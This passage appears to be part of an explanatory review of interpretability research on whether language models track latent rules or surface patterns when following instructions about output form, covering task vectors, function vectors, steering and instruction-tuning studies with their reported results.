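# Whether language models track latent rules when they follow instructions about style and repetition

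## What a meta-instruction is and what it would mean to track a latent rule

Large language models produce text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. People direct them with instructions in ordinary language, many of which concern the form of the answer more than its topic, such as "reply formally," "use three sentences," or "do not repeat yourself." Models often comply, but what happens inside them when they do is much less clear. A model may form an internal state that represents the rule, or it may reproduce patterns of wording and format that usually accompany such requests in its training text.

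Suppose a user types "Write six symbols alternating between A and B, but end unexpectedly", and the sequence A, B, A, B, A already follows. The alternating pattern continues with B, but following the instruction means writing something else. This prompt is lightly reworded from one that Tomasz Korbak submitted to a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) published the original in *Inverse Scaling*, along with the other winning entries. In the original, the model can choose only A or B, and A counts as correct. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that "unexpected" is underspecified (a C or a 7 would surprise a reader too), but the crowdworkers who checked a sample of the items agreed with the intended answer every time.

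The same conflict between an instruction and the text before the answer also occurs in ordinary use. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) records a conversation in which a user asked the model Qwen3 how to call a nested function in Python and received a tutorial of about 500 words. The user then wrote "Reflect on your response." Qwen3 produced a second tutorial in the same style. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

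### The term "meta-instruction"

The term "meta-instruction" has no settled definition. In *Find the Intention of Instruction* (2024), it means a wrapper that tells a model to pick the instruction that best fits a given response from several candidates. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) uses it for general advice on working through a puzzle, such as warnings against common pitfalls. In *Meta Template*, a documentation page for the model-evaluation tool AISBench, "Meta instruction" labels the line that opens a conversation and assigns the model its role as an assistant. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) uses a related term, "meta-prompt", for the text surrounding a set of worked examples.

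The A/B prompt fits a different sense, in which a meta-instruction is about the manner or form of the output (style, length, repetition, pattern) rather than its subject matter. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) use "instruction" in nearly the same sense in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, to mean a self-contained constraint on one aspect of the output that a user can attach to many different requests. For example, "List some facts about Lionel Messi" is the base request, and "ensuring the output is valid JSON" (a data format) is the constraint. Separating the two distinguishes the ability to follow the constraint from factual knowledge, since a model that knows nothing about Messi can still produce valid JSON.

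Stolfo and colleagues study constraints on format, on length, and on the use of particular words. Word constraints are a borderline case, since a ban on the word "AI" limits what an answer can discuss as well as how it is written. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) arranges similar constraints in opposing pairs that a short program can check: JSON or markdown, commands or statements, a keyword at least twice or never. Automatic checking avoids much of the argument over whether a model obeyed, but it also skews the evidence towards instructions that are easy to score. "End unexpectedly" is hard to score unless researchers restrict the answers to A and B.

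### Latent rules

A latent rule is the rule that generates the correct outputs of a task. The text may not state it, and the same rule can take many surface forms. For example, the rule behind the A/B prompt is roughly "alternate between two items, then break the alternation at the last place", which doesn't depend on the items being letters.

| Surface form | Already written | Continuing the pattern | Obeying the rule (one option) |
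|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | A, B, A, B, A | B | A |
| Colours | red, blue, red, blue, red | blue | red |
| Sentence openings | Five sentences that open by turns with "Yesterday" and "Today" | A sentence that opens with "Today" | A sentence that opens with "Yesterday" |

The rows share almost no words. A system that had the rule in a fully general form could switch between them with no loss in performance. Psychologists call this property role-filler independence, meaning that a relation stays the same whatever items fill its roles.

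People do not transfer rules perfectly across surface forms either. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 participants simple questions about everyday situations. Participants were right 64% of the time when a question concerned a compass direction relative to a distant place such as Milwaukee, but 58% of the time when it concerned a nearby object such as a painting, though the same geography governs both. Studdiford and Lupyan also cite an earlier finding that people who can state the rule for even numbers often mistake 798 for an odd one. Perfect transfer is therefore too strict a test of whether a system has a rule. A fairer test would require well more transfer than shared wording would explain.

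### How a transformer arrives at the next symbol

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the fifth symbol can hold information about the fourth symbol, or about the word "unexpectedly" further back. Other components transform each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its result to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer.

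The model uses the final vector at the last token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. After A, B, A, B, A, whatever makes the model favour A or B next must be somewhere in the activations, whether it is a rule or a verbal habit. Some mechanisms clearly favour B. For example, an induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it, and in this sequence B has followed A twice.

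A base model is trained only to predict text, using very large collections of it. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, for example on responses that people rated highly. *The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) illustrates the difference by giving written instructions to GPT-2, an early base model. When asked to write questions about the highlights of a news story, GPT-2 instead continued the highlights in 24% of the outputs examined. About half of its outputs on this task contained a type of question that the instructions expressly forbade. On another task, it produced more instructions in 19% of cases.

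This behavior is not strange for a text predictor, since one instruction often follows another in documents. GPT-2 is small and very old by the field's standards, and its scores don't show what later models can do. But its errors clearly illustrate pattern continuation, which means extending a regularity in the earlier text regardless of what the instruction requires.

### Two explanations, each of which could be false

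A model tracks a latent rule if it has an internal state that represents the rule, changes with the evidence, and causes the output to follow the rule. In surface pattern matching, the model produces output from regularities in word sequences and formats, with no internal state that represents the rule. Stated this loosely, either explanation could fit almost any result, so each needs to be specific enough to rule some results out.

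Tracking requires a state that meets three criteria:

- (a) Paraphrases share it. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) lists ten wordings of a single instruction, among them "Answer in {language}" and "Use {language} for your response". If a model tracks the rule, all ten should lead to much the same state.
- (b) It differs between rules whose text so far is identical. "Alternate between A and B" and "alternate, but end unexpectedly" both permit A, B, A, B, A. The state at the fifth symbol must already differ, because the sixth symbol will.
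- (c) Altering it changes the output. If a researcher replaces the state for "end unexpectedly" with the state for plain alternation, the model should write B.

Criterion (b) is nearly useless without (a), because any change in a prompt leaves some trace in the activations. Together they make a stricter test. For example, "end unexpectedly" is worded much like "end expectedly" and almost nothing like "spoil the pattern at the last symbol". The model's states for "end unexpectedly" should lie closer to those for "end expectedly" if they record wording, and closer to those for "spoil the pattern at the last symbol" if they represent rules.

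Surface matching predicts that a model's behaviour depends on wording, format and frequency in the training text. The model should then follow an instruction in a common phrasing but miss one with the same meaning in a rare phrasing. A change of layout should affect its behaviour even when the meaning stays the same. It should also fail at rules whose correct outputs seldom occur in ordinary text, however clearly the user explains them. Some evidence fits these predictions. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites findings that minor formatting changes can shift accuracy drastically, and that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

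Success where wording, format and frequency all favour the wrong answer would count against surface matching. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) use invented languages to look for such cases. They argue against the claim that token co-occurrence, surface syntax and similar symbolic patterns ultimately explain what models do. In one comparison, two prompts contain the same list of rare letter pairs. One asks for a story in ordinary English, the other for a story in a language built from the pairs. If exposure to the pairs were enough to bring them into the output, both stories should contain them at similar rates. The rates differed reliably in four of the five model configurations. The comparison is an imperfect behavioural analogue of criterion (b) because, as Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge, the prompts also differed in other respects.

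### Why the output alone cannot decide

If a model writes A as its sixth symbol, it may have tracked the rule. It may instead have learned to avoid the obvious next item whenever "unexpectedly" appears nearby, which would work for this phrasing and fail for others. Or it may have missed the alternation altogether, as McKenzie and colleagues suspect of the smallest models that sometimes answered correctly.

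A model can satisfy an instruction by accident. When Stolfo and colleagues removed the format instructions from their prompts, about 10% of the outputs still satisfied them. For example, a model might rephrase a sentence without using a comma and so meet a "no commas" constraint it never received.

Wrong answers are also ambiguous. Zimmerman and colleagues point out that a model may fail because it has no representation of the rule, or because it has one but cannot produce the right form from it. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between competence and performance, and Studdiford and Lupyan investigated this distinction by intervening on models. They located neurons that respond to the abstract structure of an everyday situation and others that respond to its specific content, then perturbed both. The models encoded both kinds of information, but the content-sensitive neurons were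 disproportionately responsible for the human-like pattern of answers. The task was everyday causal reasoning, not following instructions, but the result is still a warning that a model can encode abstract information while something else drives the behaviour under study.

Saying that a model is "only pattern matching" does not help unless we specify the level of the pattern. "B follows A" is a pattern, but so are "alternating lists go on alternating" and "when someone asks for a surprise at the end, the last item departs from the ones before it". An internal state that represented this last regularity would represent a latent rule. Zimmerman and colleagues make the general point that if patterns at any level of abstraction qualify, essentially everything their models did was pattern matching. Studdiford and Lupyan use the term in this broad sense, for a process that draws on knowledge at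 several levels of abstraction and is not a shallow substitute for thinking.

In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) treats a language model as a mapping from contexts to probabilities for the next token. He attributes outputs that resemble reasoning to statistical regularities and "approximate statistical invariances" in that mapping. This seems right as a description of the input and output, but it would be equally right for a model that met all three criteria. For example, a model that responds similarly to ten paraphrases has an invariance of the kind Højer describes. He objects to the idea that models run explicit logical mechanisms, but tracking a rule does not require them. Evidence can settle whether the regularities are only "surface" ones.

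### Reading and altering activations

The criteria concern internal states, so testing them requires methods that examine activations. One such method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether the prompt called for an unexpected ending. A successful probe shows that the information is present in those activations, but not that the model uses it.

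Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher could take the activation at the fifth symbol in the "end unexpectedly" run and insert it into a run with plain alternation. If the model then writes A, the copied activation has a causal effect on the choice, but the result doesn't show whether it encoded "break the pattern" or only "write A".

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to activations to push the model towards a behaviour. Stolfo and colleagues built theirs from N pairs of prompts, identical except that one member of each pair contained the instruction. At a chosen layer they took the residual stream at the last token with the instruction (x⁺) and without it (x), averaged the differences and scaled the result to length one:

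v = (1/N) Σ (x⁺ᵢ − xᵢ),  u = v / ‖v‖

Averaging over many base requests should cancel the effect of the topic, such as Messi, and leave the effect of the JSON instruction. They then added c·u to the residual stream on a new prompt. For format instructions, they set c so that the activation's component along u matched its average on prompts that contained the instruction. With no instruction in the text, compliance rose from about 10% to about 30%.

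Steering of this kind shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but not that the model uses that direction when it follows a written instruction. The vector may also encode more than intended. In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Model* (2024), vectors for positive or negative sentiment derived from restaurant reviews tended to make the output mention food, and *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) documents side effects on features such as evaluative language.

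Reading activations and altering them are most informative when done together. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) first found that metaphorical and literal language separate along a direction in the activations of several models, then showed that intervening on that direction changes what the models write. This is the kind of evidence criterion (c) calls for, though only for one feature of style and on simple English examples. But metaphoricity is a property of text, and a model could represent it well without representing an instruction to use metaphors.

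## The view that models build an internal representation of the instructed task

A prompt can give a language model a task without describing it. After "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", for instance, a model may write "Yellow", although the word "colour" isn't in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's parameters don't change, so any information about what the task is must be in its activations.

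In 2023, two research groups studied models that were given examples of a task in the prompt. Both found that, for many simple tasks, a single vector in the model's activations carries much of the examples' effect, and that inserting this vector while the model processes another prompt makes it perform the task there too. This is the best evidence that a model can represent a task rather than merely continue the text. Later work found similar vectors when the prompt contained a written instruction instead of examples, which is closer to a user typing "reply formally".

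### Task vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposes that the model handles such a prompt in two stages. The earlier layers condense the examples into a vector, θ, and the later layers apply θ to the query (here, corn). An ordinary run can't confirm this. The earlier layers have access to the query, so θ might contain information about corn in particular. The later layers can still attend to the examples, so they might not depend on θ.

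Hendel and colleagues computed θ from a prompt that ended in a dummy query, "Plum →", so that θ would not depend on the real query. They saved the activation at the final arrow after an intermediate layer as θ. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with θ. If the model writes "Yellow", it can only have got the task from θ.

They tried this on seven models and 18 tasks, such as translating a word, giving the next letter of the alphabet and naming a country's capital. The procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without θ, the models reached only 10–20%.

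In a second experiment, they left the examples in place and inserted the vector for a different task. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list and the vector came from prompts about picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. When the examples called for the past tense and the vector for the "-ing" form, it wrote the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

### Function vectors, step by step

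A task vector in this sense is the whole activation at one token, so it contains whatever else the model has computed there. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the part that represents the task. They first averaged the whole activation at the last token across many antonym prompts and added the average to a prompt without examples. GPT-J, a base model with six billion parameters, then produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. They next traced the effect to individual attention heads.

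1. Take many prompts for one task that the model answers correctly, such as lists of countries with their capitals. Record the output of every attention head at the last token, and average it over the prompts. The particular countries should mostly cancel out, leaving what the prompts have in common.
2. Spoil the prompts by shuffling the answers, so that Japan goes with Santiago and Chile with Paris. Run the model on a spoiled prompt, replace the output of one head with its average from step 1, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes. Repeat for every head.
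3. Select the heads with the highest scores across many tasks, and add up their averages for the task in question. The sum is the function vector.
4. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt that gives no useful information about the task.

The score in step 2 is the causal indirect effect of a head:

CIE(a | p̃) = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the spoiled prompt, a is the head's output, ā is its average over the intact prompts, and f(…)[y] is the probability the model assigns to the right answer y. If replacing a with ā raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.05 to 0.20 on a spoiled prompt, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. Averaging the scores over prompts and tasks gives the ranking for step 3.

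Very few heads scored highly. Todd and colleagues used 10 heads for GPT-J and 100 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has more than 5,000 heads. Their main results cover six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, countries' capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
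|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These percentages cover only queries that the model got right when it had ten good examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores rather than how good the model is at the task. The vector was somewhat less effective on 34 further tasks, with 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 with no examples.

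The vector seems to do more than make certain words more likely, such as the names of capitals. That effect alone would be a regularity in vocabulary and not a rule. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors do often encode the vocabulary of the answers, but that a vector rebuilt from this information alone was not enough to trigger the task. The original vector also lost most of its effect when they added it in the late layers, whereas a simple push towards certain words should work in any layer. The vector therefore seems to depend on computation in later layers.

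If the vector v simply shifted a word's representation to its antonym's, then hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot, which together imply that v is zero. No fixed shift can turn each word of a pair into the other, so the model must use the vector in a way that depends on the word.

### Vectors from written instructions

Users who give an instruction usually give no examples, so the results above might not apply to following instructions. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the method to test this. They used 50 of the datasets that Todd and colleagues had assembled. A large model wrote candidate instructions for each task, such as "Map a country to its capital city", and Davidson and colleagues kept the five that worked best for each.

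An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they needed another way to corrupt the prompt. They replaced the instruction with a string of tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability, a passage of ordinary text, or an instruction for another task, and averaged the scores over all three. The rest of the procedure was the same, with the top 20 heads forming the vector.

When Davidson and colleagues added the vectors to prompts that contained only the query, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They had not expected this, because people can word an instruction in so many ways that the model's representation of it might be too diffuse for a few heads to capture. The representation was more diffuse for instructions than for examples, with lower scores for the top heads. The vectors were much more effective in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

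However, the heads were mostly different. Of the 20 top heads for instructions and the 20 for examples, only 7 were the same in the Llama-3.2-3B models and only 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. This is still more than chance would produce, since the 8B model has about a thousand heads and two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. But one would expect more overlap if the model translated both kinds of prompt into a single internal statement of the task. Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples engage different, partly overlapping mechanisms.

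They also built two kinds of mixed vector. The first used the heads that mattered for instructions, but with the average outputs those heads had produced on examples. The second used the heads that mattered for examples, with their average outputs on instructions. Both did worse than the ordinary vectors. The first usually did better than the second, which suggests that the heads for instructions play a minor part in learning from examples, while the heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

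Adding both vectors at once generally gave higher accuracy than adding either alone. Part of the gain may come from a stronger intervention rather than from different information in the two vectors, because Davidson and colleagues found that adding the same vector twice worked about as well for some models and tests. The small overlap between the heads is better evidence that the vectors carry different information, although the researchers acknowledge that a common representation could still exist somewhere their method doesn't look.

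### The end of the instruction

Function vectors come from the last token of the prompt, after the model has read both the instruction and the query. The model might work out the task only when it needs to answer. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, asked whether the model already represents the task at the end of the instruction, before it has seen the query.

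They studied OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training: the base model, a version trained further on sample answers, and a version trained after that on preferences between answers. Their main tasks came in pairs that shared the same queries. For adjectives, one instruction asked for the comparative form and the other for the antonym. For animals, one asked for the typical colour and the other whether the animal can fly. Any difference in the model's answers to the same query can therefore only come from the instruction.

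Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran the model on the full prompt and saved the activation at the instruction's last token, usually a full stop. They call these activations instruction vectors. They then ran the model on the query alone, preceded by a filler token, and copied the saved activation onto the filler at one or more layers. If the right answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, the saved activation must have carried information about the task.

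The right answer moved up the ranking, but not far. Reciprocal rank is 1 when the right answer comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. In the one-billion-parameter models, the best pair of layers for each of the four main tasks raised it by 0.04 to 0.17 on average. On two of four additional tasks from BigBench, a public collection of tests, the gain was at most 0.01 in every model. The full stop carries some usable information about the instruction, but these gains don't show that it carries all the model needs.

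Bigoulaeva and colleagues also report that layers are "superadditive", meaning that two together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The clearest case is the flying question in the small base model, where copying layers 4 and 8 together raised the reciprocal rank by 0.17. Neither layer alone was among the ten best settings, the lowest of which reached 0.05. If this is common, studies that test one component at a time, such as those that score attention heads, will underestimate components that work only in combination.

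It is less clear whether this is common. For antonyms in the small model trained on sample answers, layer 3 gave 0.14 both alone and combined with layer 14 or 15. The statistical test doesn't resolve this, because it also finds a highly significant result for "pairs" made of the same layer twice, even though a positive effect can't be larger than twice itself.

Their boldest claim is that instruction vectors act as circuit selectors, which determine the route information takes through the later layers. To investigate this, they traced paths through the model by following the tokens each head attended to most. Different instructions activated nearly the same heads in the earliest layers but different heads in later ones. This is consistent with the claim, but they did not intervene on the paths, so it doesn't show that the vector caused the later difference. They also ran the analysis only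 on the one-billion-parameter models.

### What instruction tuning adds

According to Bigoulaeva and colleagues, base models already form instruction vectors, and instruction tuning lets those vectors select a circuit. The first claim has good support, because a linear probe could identify an instruction's task from its last token in both base and tuned models.

The second half is harder to reconcile with Bigoulaeva and colleagues' own measurements. By reciprocal rank, copying the vectors helped the small base model at least as much as the small tuned ones. The tuned models did better on another measure, the raw score the model assigns to the right answer, but the researchers treat that measure as secondary because a large activation can inflate the scores of all tokens.

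Results from Davidson and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite. They added instruction vectors from tuned models to the corresponding base models. In three of the base models, accuracy rose almost to the level of the tuned model, although in the Llama-3.2 models the vectors had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy. A base model that benefits in this way can already use the vector but lacks the ability to produce a good one from a written instruction.

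The two studies might be compatible, because Bigoulaeva and colleagues examined the end of the instruction, while Davidson and colleagues examined the end of the whole prompt. Neither study tested this, but perhaps a base model encodes the instruction as it processes it but fails to carry that information forward to the point where its answer begins, and tuning improves this transfer.

### Paraphrases, evidence and intervention

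Of the three criteria for tracking a latent rule, the best supported is (c), that altering the internal state changes the output.

Hendel and colleagues' conflict experiment is almost exactly the test that (c) describes. They replaced the state for one task with the state for another, and the output changed accordingly. Todd and colleagues found a similar effect when a task vector conflicted with the wording of the prompt. When they added the antonym vector at the end of "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym 52.7% of the time, against 2.4% without the vector.

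As with steering vectors, though, the model may not depend on the inserted vector in an ordinary run. The vector may also work only on tasks where the model is already fairly competent. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested vectors for 12 tasks in six models and found that they worked best on tasks that a model could partly do without them. For spelling a word backwards, accuracy with the vector ranged from 3% to 39%.

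There is a fair amount of evidence on paraphrases, but all of it has some weakness. Todd and colleagues' vectors kept most of their effect across 20 prompt layouts, but changing the layout is a mild kind of paraphrase. Nadaf went further and wrote eight phrasings of each task, including "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". A vector from one phrasing usually worked in another. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the drop was under 10 percentage points for antonyms, plurals and past tenses, and about 18 points for translation into Spanish. However, each phrasing contained a keyword for the task, so the prompts that received the vector already included a hint about what to do.

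Bigoulaeva and colleagues collected 200 paraphrases of each instruction, and their probe assigned instructions to the right task with over 98% accuracy. This accuracy could also depend partly on vocabulary, since many ways of asking for an antonym contain the word "opposite". A better test would hold back every paraphrase that shares a keyword with the others.

Nadaf's results also complicate the criterion itself. Once Nadaf controlled for which task a pair of vectors belonged to, their closeness barely predicted whether one could replace the other. Two vectors that point in rather different directions can apparently have the same effect, so a test of (a) should swap the paraphrases' states and look at the output rather than measure how close their vectors are.

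If a list of examples counts as another surface form of the same rule, Davidson and colleagues' results are evidence against (a). In the attention heads that instructions and examples share, activity was more similar between short and long instructions than between instructions and examples. The model's state seems stable when an instruction is reworded, but much less so when examples replace it.

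There is less evidence on (b), that the state differs between rules that agree on the text so far. The paired instructions in OLMo-2 show that the state differs when the query is the same, and Hendel and colleagues' vectors for "first item" and "last item" show this for lists. But these tasks end after one output token, so they can't test rules that agree for a while and then diverge, such as "alternate" and "alternate, but end unexpectedly".

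Some work examines how the state changes with evidence. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a function vector from each prompt, instead of averaging over many, to study how individual examples contribute to it. If the conjecture is right, every new example shifts the state a little. This would be a kind of updating, but a system that only pooled surface features of the examples would also compute a weighted sum, so linear addition alone isn't enough to determine which is happening.

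### From one-word tasks to meta-instructions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns tasks that map one word to another. These tasks specify what to answer, whereas a meta-instruction specifies how to answer. A few of the tasks are closer to meta-instructions. Capitalising a word, for example, changes its form but not its meaning, and Nadaf expected vectors for this task to fail. They reached accuracies between 41% and 87% in the Llama and Gemma models but stayed below 9% in the Mistral models. So a vector can carry an instruction about form, at least in some models and for one word at a time.

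Todd and colleagues found hints of a broader effect when they had GPT-J write several tokens and added the vector at each step. The vector for translating a word into French sometimes led the model to translate the rest of the sentence as well, which resembles following an instruction about manner, such as "answer in French". Because the experimenters added the vector at every token, this doesn't show that the model would have kept following the instruction on its own. The steering vectors that Stolfo and colleagues built for format instructions concern whole responses, but researchers have to add those to the model too.

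Bigoulaeva and colleagues' experiments include one meta-instruction, more or less by accident. The instruction about flying has two sentences, and the second, which tells the model to print "yes" or "no", concerns only the format. When they traced paths from each token to the answer, the largest number started from the full stop after the first sentence. They take this to mean that the model already had a complete instruction by then and tended to use it. The heads active at the second full stop also differed markedly from those at the first. One instruction in small models can't establish much, but it is a reason not to assume that a model stores how to answer in the same way as what the answer is about.

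Unlike any word-to-word task, many meta-instructions require different things depending on what the model has already written. "Do not repeat yourself" rules out nothing at the first word of a reply but a great deal by the tenth sentence. In "Write six symbols alternating between A and B, but end unexpectedly", if the first symbol is A, the rule requires B at the fourth symbol and forbids it at the sixth. A fixed vector representing the rule could still be enough if later layers combined it with a record of the position and the symbols so far. The experiments with function vectors make such a vector plausible, but they don't test whether models combine it with that record.

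## The view that surface regularities account for most instruction-following

A model can represent something like a task in its activations, but its everyday compliance may not depend much on that representation. Helpful answers follow a recognisable pattern. They keep to the topic, use lists where people usually do, and then stop. A model that had learned this pattern, and that copied labels and formats from the prompt, might appear to follow instructions on most requests without representing the rules behind them.

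### Misleading prompts that worked

In 2021 many researchers assumed that prompts help models for the same reason that instructions help people. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 prompt templates in five categories:

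- Instructive templates described the task, as in "Are we justified in saying that…?"
- Moderately misleading templates asked for a related task, such as judging whether one sentence paraphrases the other.
- Extremely misleading templates asked for something unrelated, such as whether the text is sports news.
- Irrelevant templates put a stray remark between the sentences, for instance about boiling bonito flakes for too long.
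- Null templates contained the two sentences and nothing else.

Models with between 235 million and 175 billion parameters learned the task from a few labelled examples as quickly with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Misleading templates gave mixed results. The models usually did much worse with null templates, so they weren't ignoring the added text.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the labelled examples also reveal the task. After seeing 32 pairs of sentences with the right answers, a person might ignore the instruction too. The results without examples are stronger evidence. T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 78% with a proper instruction and 78% with "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the second prompt would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

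The answer words mattered more than the templates. With an instructive template and 32 examples, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered one model's median accuracy by 22.2 percentage points. The three-billion-parameter T0 learned faster from a misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a proper question answered with "cat" or "dog". The models seem to have already associated "yes" with one sentence following from another, and the instruction could do little to change that.

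The claim that people would do better is partly an assumption. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), which reuses the setup, states the assumption that people who read prompts as instructions should do much better with instructive prompts than with misleading ones. But someone who saw two sentences and a strange question might also guess what the experimenter wanted. Webson and Pavlick themselves point out that a person can understand an instruction and still ignore it.

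### Instruction tuning without the instructions' meaning

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, studied what models learn during instruction tuning. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on a public collection of tasks and tested it on other tasks from the collection. In one version, they removed the meaning from the task definitions, keeping only the list of permitted answers for classification tasks and deleting the definition for the rest. Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models given full definitions.

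A second version kept the definitions but used "delusive" examples, which had the right format but wrong answers. With up to 50 training instances per task, these worked almost as well as correct examples.

They also compared the models with random guessing among the permitted answers. Before tuning, T5 gave exactly the right answer on 12.8% of classification items. Tuning on a single instance per task raised this to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% from guessing. The same tuning raised the share of outputs that were permitted answers from 27% to 97%, so nearly all of the gain could have come from learning the answer format. With 200 instances per task the score reached 52%, which learning the format alone can't explain.

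However, each version removed one source of information and left another. When Kung and Peng cut the definitions, the prompts still contained two worked examples, and research on function vectors shows that examples alone can convey a task. Delusive examples also lowered scores when they appeared in the test prompts, so the tuned models did use the examples' content. The experiments show that the definitions were largely redundant in these prompts, but they do not show that the models could not use them.

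Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) found in *Did You Read the Instructions?* that performance dropped substantially only when they removed the parts of a task definition that describe the output, especially the labels. An algorithm could delete 60% of the tokens with no loss in performance. This fits the surface view, but it is less damaging for meta-instructions than for other instructions, because a meta-instruction such as "Reply in valid JSON" describes the output, which is the part of the definition that the models used.

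A prompt's format line can also reveal the task. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) varies only the opening instruction and keeps a line such as "Return only one word: positive or negative." When that line follows a piece of text, it is almost enough to specify sentiment classification, so a model could answer correctly without using the opening instruction.

Kung and Peng repeated the definition experiment on two later models. With LLaMA-7B they again found only a small loss, from 59.2% to 56.6% on classification. But Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on a broad range of user requests, depended more on the definitions. On tasks that call for free text, its score for overlap with the reference answers fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when they simplified the definition at test time.

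In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) ran related checks on three model families from 2024: Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5. They ordinarily asked the models for yes/no judgements, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. When they instead asked whether the sentence contained the letter "a" a given number of times, a linear probe on the output tokens became 10 points less accurate at recovering the original judgement. The models seem to have at least partly dropped the old task, which T0++ apparently failed to do.

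Performance still fell by up to 20.9 points when Waldis and colleagues told the models to write "no" for acceptable sentences and "yes" for the others. The average with the usual answer words was about 66%, so the reversal left the models at or below chance. Models of this generation appear more sensitive to the question, but they still have difficulty with an unusual meaning for "yes".

### Tuning on answers alone

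In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on good responses without showing them the instructions. Ordinary instruction tuning raises the probability of a response y given an instruction x, or p(y | x). Response tuning, as they call their method, replaces the instruction with an empty string, so training can raise only p(y).

The experiment trained two base models, each with seven billion parameters, on 1,030 responses from LIMA, a small instruction-tuning dataset, without the matching instructions. A language model then compared these response-tuned models' answers to new instructions with answers from the same base models after ordinary instruction tuning. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The response-tuned models won about 43% of the comparisons, while the untuned base models won under 5%.

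Hewitt and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The model might have relied on the labels "user" and "assistant" in the prompt, but with the neutral labels A and B the win rate was still 41.8%. About a tenth of the responses began by restating the question, and rewriting these made almost no difference. Developers increasingly mix instruction data into pretraining, but the developers of OLMo, one of the two models, had not deliberately done so.

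An, Kim and Kim found the same effect in Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Mistral (*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, 2024). They also measured the share of a prompt's individual requirements that a model met, which is closer to the question about meta-instructions. Response-tuned Llama met 69%, and the ordinarily tuned version met 77%. For the larger Gemma model, the figures were 74% and 79%.

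One prompt asked for exam questions about thermodynamics, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model supplied bracketed keywords, but put them before the questions and separated them with commas. Paired training seems to help with these formatting details. Still, 69% is high for a model whose tuning data contained no instructions, although a sensible answer will meet some requirements anyway.

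### Tuning on one narrow task

Response tuning might work because it teaches what good answers look like across many topics. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues tuned the same base models on instruction-response pairs from a single task, where the responses would be bad answers to most requests.

| Tuning data | Number of examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
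| Varied responses without instructions | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Requests for Python snippets | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes from their names | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
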